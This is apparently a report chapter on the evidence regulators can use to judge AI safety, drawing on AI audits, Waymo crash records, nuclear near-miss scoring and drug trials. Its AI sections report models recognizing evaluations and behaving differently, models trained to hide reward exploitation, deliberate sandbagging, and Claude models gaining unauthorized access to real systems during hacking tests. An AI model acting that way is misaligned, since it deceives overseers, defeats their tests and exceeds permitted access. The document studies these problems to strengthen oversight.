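In 2014 researchers reported that Volkswagen diesel cars that had passed laboratory emissions tests emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on ordinary roads. Volkswagen had programmed the cars to recognize the laboratory test and run more cleanly during it. Repeating the test would not have revealed this, because the test itself triggered the cleaner running.

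A similar problem arises in tests of AI models without anyone programming it in. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which may change how it behaves. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios with such a model and sees no bad behavior. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of bad behavior under test conditions. But in about 960 of the scenarios, the model considered that it might be in a test. If the regulator wants to know how the model behaves when it does not consider this, only the other 40 count, and the upper bound is about 7%. Even that may be too low, because those 40 scenarios may also have given the model the least incentive to behave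 badly.

The 96% figure does not show that the suspicion changed the model's behavior, since a model might behave well whether or not it thinks somebody is watching. The test results could also still carry over to ordinary use if the model suspected a test just as often when working for customers. A regulator should therefore ask a developer how often the model suspects a test, both during testing and in ordinary use.

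Measuring either rate may become harder. Testers often look for evaluation awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but AISI finds that the latest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The absence of any written mention of being tested is therefore becoming weaker evidence that a model did not recognize the test.

Running more tests cannot show which of two explanations is right if both predict the same results. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes this point about AI systems that judge people, such as job applicants. One of its examples is an epidemic in which the number of recorded cases depends on how many people are infected and what share of infections doctors detect. A low count could mean a small outbreak or a large one with poor detection, and more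 counts of the same kind cannot show which. Likewise, a model with a clean test record may behave well everywhere, or only when its input looks like a test. To tell which, a regulator needs a different kind of evidence, such as records of what the model does in real use.

AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested after the hacking incident and that newer models behaved better. But XenoSpectrum reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognized that they were being tested.

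Evaluation awareness can make a model look worse as well as better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid, so its behavior can overstate the danger in ordinary use. In these four cases, however, the models harmed real systems.

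### Planting a flaw for auditors to find

How reassuring a clean result is depends on how often the test would have found a problem. Let q be the chance, before the test, that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and d the chance that the test detects the flaw if it exists. If the test never raises a false alarm, the chance that the model is flawed after a clean result is

q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)]

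Measuring d requires models with known flaws, and nobody knows which ordinary models have hidden ones. In a blinded audit, one team trains a flaw into a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Because the organizers know what the flaw is, they can count how often the auditors miss it and so calculate the test's rate of missed harms.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a blinded audit at Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring system that developers use to train models, and to hide that it was doing so. Of the four teams that investigated the model, the three that had its weights and training data found the hidden objective, and the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not.

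A success rate of three out of four is encouraging, but with such a small sample the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same flaw, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would find others. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), other Anthropic researchers gave AI agents the same problem. A single agent found the answer in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled many separate investigations found it in 42%.

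The table applies the formula to these detection rates and, for comparison, to a test that finds 95% of flaws. It assumes a 10% chance, before testing, that the model has the flaw.

| Audit | Chance of detecting the flaw | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0% | 10% |
| One AI agent | 13% | 8.8% |
| Pooled AI agents | 42% | 6.1% |
| Human teams | 75% | 2.7% |
| A very good test | 95% | 0.6% |

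A clean report from the single agent should barely lower the estimated chance of a flaw, while one from the very good test would cut it to about a twentieth of its previous value.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder exercise that AISI ran. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and a second team could not reliably identify those models. Briefly training the sandbagging models on a correct example of the task recovered their full ability. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so an auditor who treated every improvement as proof of sandbagging would raise false alarms. A regulator should ask how often an audit misses sandbagging and how often it raises false alarms. If the false alarm rate were large, the formula above would need an extra term.

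By the rule of three, a regulator would need to see auditors find 60 out of 60 planted flaws in blinded audits to be 95% confident that their method misses fewer than 5% of flaws. The human teams at Anthropic had only one planted flaw to find, and AISI's exercise involved five models. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training, so a good detection rate on planted flaws may not carry over.

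Without planted answers, it is hard to tell how many cases a search has missed. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts for cases of unauthorized access and found three. In August 2026, while gathering material for METR, the company discovered that the scan had left out a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four cases and no others as serious. Finding all four again is a good sign, but nobody can calculate the search's miss rate without knowing how many cases there were to find. Anthropic could have estimated it by hiding some made-up cases among the transcripts.

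### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of a misaligned model using its access inside an organization to cause a catastrophe as low, which is the kind of claim these tests are supposed to support. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend, and it could cause harm by, for example, altering the results of safety research. The rating covered the models Anthropic had by July 15, 2026, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that it used only internally.

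*making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains Anthropic's argument about misalignment risk. Anthropic considers three types: known ones, unknown ones that would appear in a wide range of situations, and unknown ones that would appear only in particular situations. For each, it multiplies the likelihood of the misalignment by the amount of harm it would do and the likelihood that nobody would stop the harm. The inputs are mostly verbal judgments such as "very unlikely", so the result is a verbal judgment too.

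Anthropic considers the type of misalignment that would appear in many situations very unlikely, but says that if it did exist, the company would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report's conclusion therefore depends heavily on this misalignment being absent. Anthropic's main evidence is that it has looked and not found it. That is good evidence only if a misaligned model could not hide from the people looking, and the first of the report's eight main claims is that Anthropic's models probably cannot. In the formula for blinded audits, this is a claim that d is high.

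Anthropic acknowledges that its models may be better at hiding, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes. The LessWrong post points out that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's hacking test when it published the report. Anthropic judged the expected harm from known misalignment to be low before it had studied a case in which its model affected real people.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

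METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

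METR and Anthropic reached the same verdict about the July models, but METR's reason was that the models were not capable enough to be unsafe. That reason would not carry over to more capable models, whereas good goals might keep a model safe as it becomes more capable. METR's tests had also failed to set an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. A regulator who accepts METR's reasoning should therefore record it with the verdict, and let the verdict lapse when a substantially more capable model appears.

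METR had also accepted an earlier conclusion while doubting the tests behind it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from the earlier models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but warned that Anthropic's evaluations might miss some misaligned reasoning. In November 2026 METR had much more access when it reviewed another part of the August report, on the danger of AI automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

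### The wider evidence on loss of control

Outside the companies' own reports, the evidence has similar weaknesses. Uuk and colleagues examined eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself, and graded loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. For each study, they asked whether the test measured the intended property, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would hold in real use. Three of the researchers scored every study separately and settled differences by majority vote. A study with a serious failing on any of these questions could count only as "speculative", however striking its result.

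Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, and the reviewers graded it "weakly plausible". Models behaved deceptively in several experiments, but it was unclear whether they were pursuing a goal or following a pattern that the artificial prompts suggested. The only two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. The collection may also overstate the evidence for the danger, because the reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, and alarming results attract more attention than null ones.

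Situational awareness, the property closest to evaluation awareness, includes a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. Uuk and colleagues graded this "weakly implausible", because the strongest study found evidence against it. Stricter scoring would have made the grade "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible". The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, and many of them tested what models know about themselves rather than whether they notice a test. AISI's 96% figure therefore doesn't show that the grade was wrong at the time, but a regulator could not use the grade to dismiss evaluation awareness in a model from late 2026.

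Uuk and colleagues recommend that regulators test for deception by watching what models do instead of asking models about themselves, because a model's answers may only repeat text from its training. That is sensible, but evaluation awareness affects this kind of test, since a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Deceptive behavior in a realistic test is a reason to investigate further, even if the model detected signs of a test. Honest behavior is reassuring only to the extent that blinded audits have shown the test can catch a model that deceives.

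## Accident and incident records of deployed systems

A deployed system's accident record comes from real operating conditions, which any test before release has to imitate. Driverless taxis have now driven enough miles for regulators to use their accident records to answer some questions about safety.

### Waymo's record

Waymo (2026) reported in June 2026 that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles through March without a human driver. They had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's newer release covers 271.3 million miles through June and reports a 95% reduction.

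These percentages are based on very few crashes. Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo's cars had three. The earlier release also implies three, so the cars apparently had no serious crash in the 51 million miles between the two releases. The table gives the counts implied by Waymo's figures, with intervals that assume the human rate is known exactly.

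| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The count of serious crashes could still rise, because Waymo lists a crash's severity as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. Three more serious crashes would lower the first reduction to 90%. Even so, chance alone could not plausibly explain a gap between 58 and three.

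Deaths are much harder to judge. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. Shaban reports that this was the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck and killed him, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

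The Waymo does not appear to have started the crash in any of these cases. But an analyst who excludes them for that reason would also have to exclude crashes from the human figures when the driver was not at fault. Waymo avoids arguments over blame by counting crashes regardless of fault in both sets of figures.

Comparisons of death rates can also go wrong by mixing miles per death with miles per involvement in a fatal crash. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, they have driven 200,000 miles per death but 100,000 miles per involvement. Zipper (2026) argued in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that nobody knows yet. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that he had used miles per death for people and miles per involvement for Waymo, which made Waymo look worse. American drivers travel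 about 80 million miles per death but about 56 million per involvement in a fatal crash.

On ordinary streets in the cities where Waymo first operated, human drivers are involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over 271 million miles. Waymo had been involved in two known fatal crashes over that distance by the end of June 2026. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the record suggests a lower risk of death without establishing it. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to judge deaths separately. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumed no deaths.

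### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It started with the crash reports that driverless-car companies must file under federal rules. Removing duplicates, incidents on private property and cases where a person was driving left 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024.

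Many of these were scrapes that an ordinary driver would never report. The three researchers therefore read every description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Of the crashes in that 22%, 64 involved Waymos with no driver, over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same places was 4.06, so the Waymo rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, based on 14 Waymo crashes.

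Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, though Waymo had only two crashes there. The study's judgments are independent, but they rely on mileage and crash descriptions that Waymo supplied. Its data also end in 2024, before Waymo did most of its driving.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

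Waymo builds its human-driver benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and a robotaxi fleet's record also counts each of its cars. It gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile. For injury crashes of any severity, it raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police, but it does not do this for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

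These choices matter a lot in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo weighted its figure toward the dense streets its cars serve. The two figures also cover different years. Even in the IIHS study, Waymo had about 75% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, so the dispute is only over how much safer the cars are.

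Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo. It therefore leaves out a crash described in Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, in which an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Police records leave out untouched vehicles too, so the contact rule applies equally to both sides, but it would hide any tendency of driverless cars to cause collisions between other road users. The record also includes almost no driving in snow.

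Injury crashes may also have fallen partly because nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 IIHS crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. But airbag crashes fell by about as much, and airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car.

Critics also question which human drivers belong in the benchmark, since the average includes drunk and distracted ones. In July 2026 researchers at Hunter College and the group Open Plans estimated that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's taxi and ride-hail drivers. Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, reports that this estimate rested on three Waymo crashes and 16 by the city's drivers. The uncertainty in a count of three alone means the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, points out that one of the three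 was the San Francisco crash in which the Waymo was stopped at a red light.

The researchers later retracted the safety comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now describes Waymo's record as encouraging but too small, and still calls for a comparison with professional drivers. That comparison is reasonable where robotaxis would mostly replace taxis.

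More miles cannot fully settle whether a self-driving car is safe, because its software changes. Waymo combines crashes from all its software releases, so a dangerous new release could go unnoticed among the good results of earlier ones. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a new release would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it is no worse. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so this would take about three and a half weeks if the whole fleet used the new release. Showing that the release is as good as the existing record would take about 270 million miles without a serious crash, which is as many miles as the record contains.

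A fix can also fail without affecting the crash figures. Waymo said that by November 17, 2025 it had fully deployed software to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. A year later the US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after that date (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. In June 2026 the company also recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A CNN investigation found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, and disruption to emergency crews (summarized in Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*).

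Outsiders can check much of Waymo's analysis, because the company publishes its data and files its crash reports with NHTSA. But Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and most of its rivals don't publish theirs. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says the missing mileage makes it impossible to know how often the other companies' cars crash. Teoh and colleagues recommend that the government require mileage figures by month and location. Without such a rule, a company whose record got worse could stop publishing its mileage.

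### Harms with nothing to count

Waymo's record was persuasive because the crash rate for human drivers was already known and because society tolerated the crashes that supplied the data. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, which helped end Uber's program, but other companies continued theirs.

Some other uses of AI meet the same conditions. Physicians make prescribing errors, so a regulator could compare the error rate of Utah's acne system with theirs. But there is no human error rate to compare with when an AI system escapes its developer's control. A regulator also cannot wait for several AI-assisted pandemics before judging whether their rate is acceptable. For such harms, it has to learn from events that stop short of disaster.

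### Scoring near misses

A precursor event is a near miss or partial failure that would have caused serious harm if one or more further safeguards had failed. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at 9% power, and the operators found the problem after about 20 minutes. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but no effective warning reached Three Mile Island. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse event, the same sequence led to the partial meltdown there, with the reactor near full power.

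The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979. Plants have to report many equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns, and analysts enter the serious ones into a model of that plant, which works much like a fault tree. They set the probability of whatever went wrong to one. Safeguards that worked keep their usual chance of failing, because they might not work next time. The model then gives the probability that the event would have led to core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

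On August 10, 2020, a violent windstorm cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators kept its cooling systems running until workers restored outside power about a day later. Storm debris began to clog a strainer on one generator's cooling-water supply, so operators had to bypass the strainer. Nobody was hurt and the core was undamaged.

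To score the event, analysts take the loss of power as given and ask what else would have had to fail. The most important route to core damage has the form

P(core damage | storm) = P(both generators fail | storm) × P(other cooling fails | no generators)

If the first probability were 0.8% and the second 10%, the score would be 0.008 × 0.1 = 0.0008. These inputs are illustrative, and the real model adds up many such routes. The Commission's score for the storm, which did no nuclear damage, was also about 0.0008, or one in 1,250, close to the threshold for a significant precursor.

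Analysts can also estimate how much a hidden fault raised the risk of an accident, even if no accident followed. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had corroded a football-sized cavity in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that this and related faults had added about six in 1,000 to the chance of core damage over a year.

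Precursor scores also give a rough check on the original risk estimate. If 1,000 reactor-years produced precursors with scores adding up to 0.05, the implied rate would be one core-damage accident in 20,000 reactor-years. This rate is based partly on real events, but an event may get a low score or none if the model leaves out the path by which it could lead to an accident.

### What an AI version would need

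The earlier example of a coding agent with permission to delete files shows how such a program could work for AI. The agent issued a wrong deletion command once in 100 tasks, and its approval check and backup each failed at the same rate. Suppose a wrong command gets past the approval check but the backup saves the data. If the backup's failures are independent of the wrong commands and the check's failures, this event scores one in 100.

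Now suppose a company finds that its agent had an administrator's account for ten tasks and did nothing wrong. A single wrong command would have destroyed the data, so if each task carried a 1% chance of one, the score is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. A reporting rule limited to visible errors would miss this event, even though it was about ten times as serious as the earlier one, which did produce an error.

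A regulator would need to agree with developers on the outcome being scored, as nuclear engineers did with core damage. "Permanent loss of customer data" is exact enough to use, while "loss of control" would need a much more exact definition. The regulator would also need a list of the safeguards between an error and that outcome, with a failure rate for each, measured in cases where the earlier safeguards had already failed. Developers would have to report how many tasks their agents perform, because the scores can't be turned into a rate without that number.

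Companies could collect most of this now for data loss. For an AI takeover, people disagree about what the steps would be, and so about how close any given event came to one. A skeptic and a worried expert could still score the same event separately and compare their figures for each safeguard.

### Incident-reporting duties

State laws have begun to require AI developers to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the most advanced models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a response to the evidence dilemma, because it generates evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate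 authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred. Its definitions closely follow California's.

California's law covers four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
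- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last item covers near misses, and it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. The others require actual harm. In 2026 developers disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and entered outside systems. Such events would probably not be reportable in California if they involved no injury or deception of the developer. The theft of model weights would probably not be reportable either if nobody had yet used them to hurt anyone. Similar rules for nuclear plants would have required a report of the accident at Three Mile Island but not of the near miss at Davis-Besse.

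Reporting deadlines affect how fast a government can respond, but the definition of a reportable incident matters more for learning. Ziosi and colleagues say that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. A lower reporting threshold would help, although it could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. Regulators could require quick reports of serious events and a periodic count of lesser ones.

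### Why reports can rise when harm does not

The number of reports depends on how much people use a system, how often it fails per use, and what share of failures someone notices and reports. Suppose reports rise from 40 one year to 120 the next. If the share of failures reported rose from 20% to 40%, the actual number of failures grew from 200 to 300. If use also doubled, the failure rate per use fell by a quarter even though reports tripled.

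Incident counts can fall because reporting rules change. Until June 2025, NHTSA required driverless-car companies to report even trivial contacts. It then raised the reporting threshold for property damage, so a later fall in reports would not show that the cars had become safer.

Companies also decide how thoroughly to look for incidents. A company that reviews every agent's actions will find more incidents than one that waits for complaints, and if the regulator treats the higher count as worse conduct, both will learn to search less thoroughly. Aviation partly avoids this by protecting people who report incidents. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. NASA warns that these reports are voluntary and cannot show how often a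 problem occurs.

An AI regulator could estimate what share of incidents a company fails to report by having inspectors review a random sample of its agent's tasks and comparing the incidents they find with the company's reports. If the company had reported 30 of the 100 incidents they found, its annual total would be about 30% of the true number, assuming the sample was representative and the inspectors missed nothing. Repeating the review each year would show whether a rise in reports came from more failures or better reporting.

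## Harms that take years to appear

If pupils learn less over several years because an AI does their homework, there is no single incident to report. By the time those pupils take an exam without the AI, its developer may have replaced it several times.

Ordinary research schedules are too slow to keep up with new AI models. In autumn 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland tested a tutor built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. They published their results in October 2026, when the model was almost two and a half years old. The AEA RCT Registry lists another tutoring trial, *The Impact of Customized AI Tutoring on Group Learning*, as running from January 2026 to June 2028.

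### Judging by an early result

A regulator that cannot wait for an outcome can use an early, measurable result in its place. Medical researchers call this a surrogate endpoint. According to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a fall in LDL cholesterol as a stand-in for a lower risk of heart attacks and similar events. A company can measure cholesterol within months, while heart attacks may take years to occur.

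The regulator needs to know whether a product's effect on the stand-in predicts its effect on the outcome. A correlation between the stand-in and the outcome is not enough to show this. Stained fingers, for example, are more common among people who get lung cancer, because smoking causes both, but washing off the stains would not prevent any cancer.

The statistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict rule. A test of whether a treatment affects the stand-in must also be a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. Later statisticians, including Molenberghs (2023), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, split the rule into separate conditions:

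- The product changes the outcome.
- The product changes the stand-in.
- The stand-in predicts the outcome.
- Among people with the same result on the stand-in, those who had the product do no better or worse than those who did not.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. If T is the outcome, S the stand-in and Z whether a person had the product, it requires

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

In other words, the product may affect the outcome only by way of the stand-in.

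Suppose a school uses scores on practice problems as a stand-in for passing an exam that pupils take without AI. The table compares 100 pupils who practice without AI with 100 who practice with it, first when the last condition holds, then when the AI does part of the pupils' work.

| Group | High practice scores | High scorers who pass | Low scorers who pass | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
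| Without AI | 40 | 80% | 30% | 50 |
| With AI, condition holds | 80 | 80% | 30% | 70 |
| With AI, condition fails | 80 | 50% | 30% | 46 |

Even when the condition fails, pupils with high practice scores pass more often than pupils with low ones, so practice scores and passes are correlated in every group. A regulator who relied on that correlation would expect AI to raise the number of passes from 50 to 70, but AI lowers it to 46.

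A stand-in is also valid only for the treatments that researchers have compared. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may be a good stand-in for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, an AI tutor that gives hints may affect learning differently from one that gives answers, so a stand-in that worked for one version could fail for the next.

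Someone also has to wait for the real outcome at least once to check the stand-in. One trial is rarely enough, because a few hundred people may be too few to show that the last condition is violated. Researchers can do better by collecting many trials and checking whether the products with the largest effects on the stand-in also had the largest effects on the outcome.

### Heart drugs that raised deaths

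Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a pilot study of 500 patients was too small to show any effect on deaths, but its results were encouraging enough for the US government's heart institute to pay for a full trial, which began enrolling patients in June 1987.

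The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient to find one that suppressed the extra beats. They found one for 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients, or 75%. Only those patients entered the main stage, where the investigators randomly assigned them to take either the drug that had worked or a placebo. Everyone in the main stage had therefore already shown the desired effect on the stand-in.

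After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) puts the risk of death on the drugs at 2.5 times the placebo rate (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped giving patients the two drugs. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%).

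The extra beats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, but the drugs also raised the risk of death in some other way, which the investigators could not explain. More early measurements would not necessarily have helped. About the same number of patients in each group fainted, developed heart failure or needed a pacemaker, so tracking these events would not have revealed the higher risk of death.

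Doctors treating patients one at a time would also have had trouble noticing the danger. Some heart attack survivors die within a year whatever they take, so a doctor who lost one patient in twelve could easily have blamed the disease. Only comparison with the placebo group showed that more than half of the deaths would probably not have happened without the drugs.

### Approving first and confirming later

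Sometimes a regulator has to act on an unvalidated stand-in. The FDA has done this since 1992 through accelerated approval, which grew out of the HIV epidemic and covers drugs for serious conditions. A company that shows an effect on a stand-in "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit may sell the drug, but must run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw its approval. Kaltenboeck and colleagues credit the route with getting important HIV and cancer drugs to patients early.

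Companies have often been late in completing the confirmatory trials that accelerated approval requires. By the end of 2021, the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, found that 104 of them still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four had trials between five and nearly twelve years late. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials.

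Most accelerated approvals are eventually confirmed. Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* found that the FDA considered the benefit verified for 60% of approvals from 1992 to 2025. Trials were still running for 26%, and 14% were no longer in force. But the FDA's confirmation can also rest on a stand-in measure. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) describes a study of 46 cancer drugs approved between 2013 and 2017. The FDA had given 63% of them regular approval, although only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. Cancer drugs that moved to regular approval between 2013 and 2023 did so on evidence of longer survival in 40% of cases, and in most of the others on evidence that tumors shrank or grew more slowly.

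Pressure to approve a drug can also lead regulators to lower the standard for the stand-in. Exondys 51 treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease in which patients lack the protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of normal to be reasonably likely to help. Patients in the trials reached less than 1%, and the FDA approved the drug anyway in 2016. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that its maker, Sarepta, has missed the deadline for confirmatory results. In November 2025, trials of two similar Sarepta drugs found no significant benefit, but the company still plans to seek full approval for them.

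Once a drug is on sale, fewer patients are willing to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. Earlier experience suggests this should help. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, found that cancer drugs took a median of 2.8 years to gain full approval if the trial was already running, and 5.6 years if it was not. Some of that gap may exist because companies with promising drugs start their trials sooner. Some trials are still delayed. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, found 24 overdue trial requirements in January 2026, seven of them more than a year late.

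An AI regulator could copy the requirement to start the follow-up study before release, but not the timetable, because even 2.8 years is longer than most AI models remain current. The regulator would therefore have to grant provisional approval to something that outlasts a single model, such as a company's line of AI tutors for schools, and the developer would have to continue the study through each update.

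### Short-term gains from AI tutors

Education is a good place to see whether early results of AI use predict later ones, because schools measure performance both with and without help. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School gave some high school students a plain chatbot based on GPT-4 while they practiced mathematics. Others got a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a control group had no AI. Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse* reports the results, relative to the control group:

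| Group | Practice with AI | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor version | 127% better | No difference |

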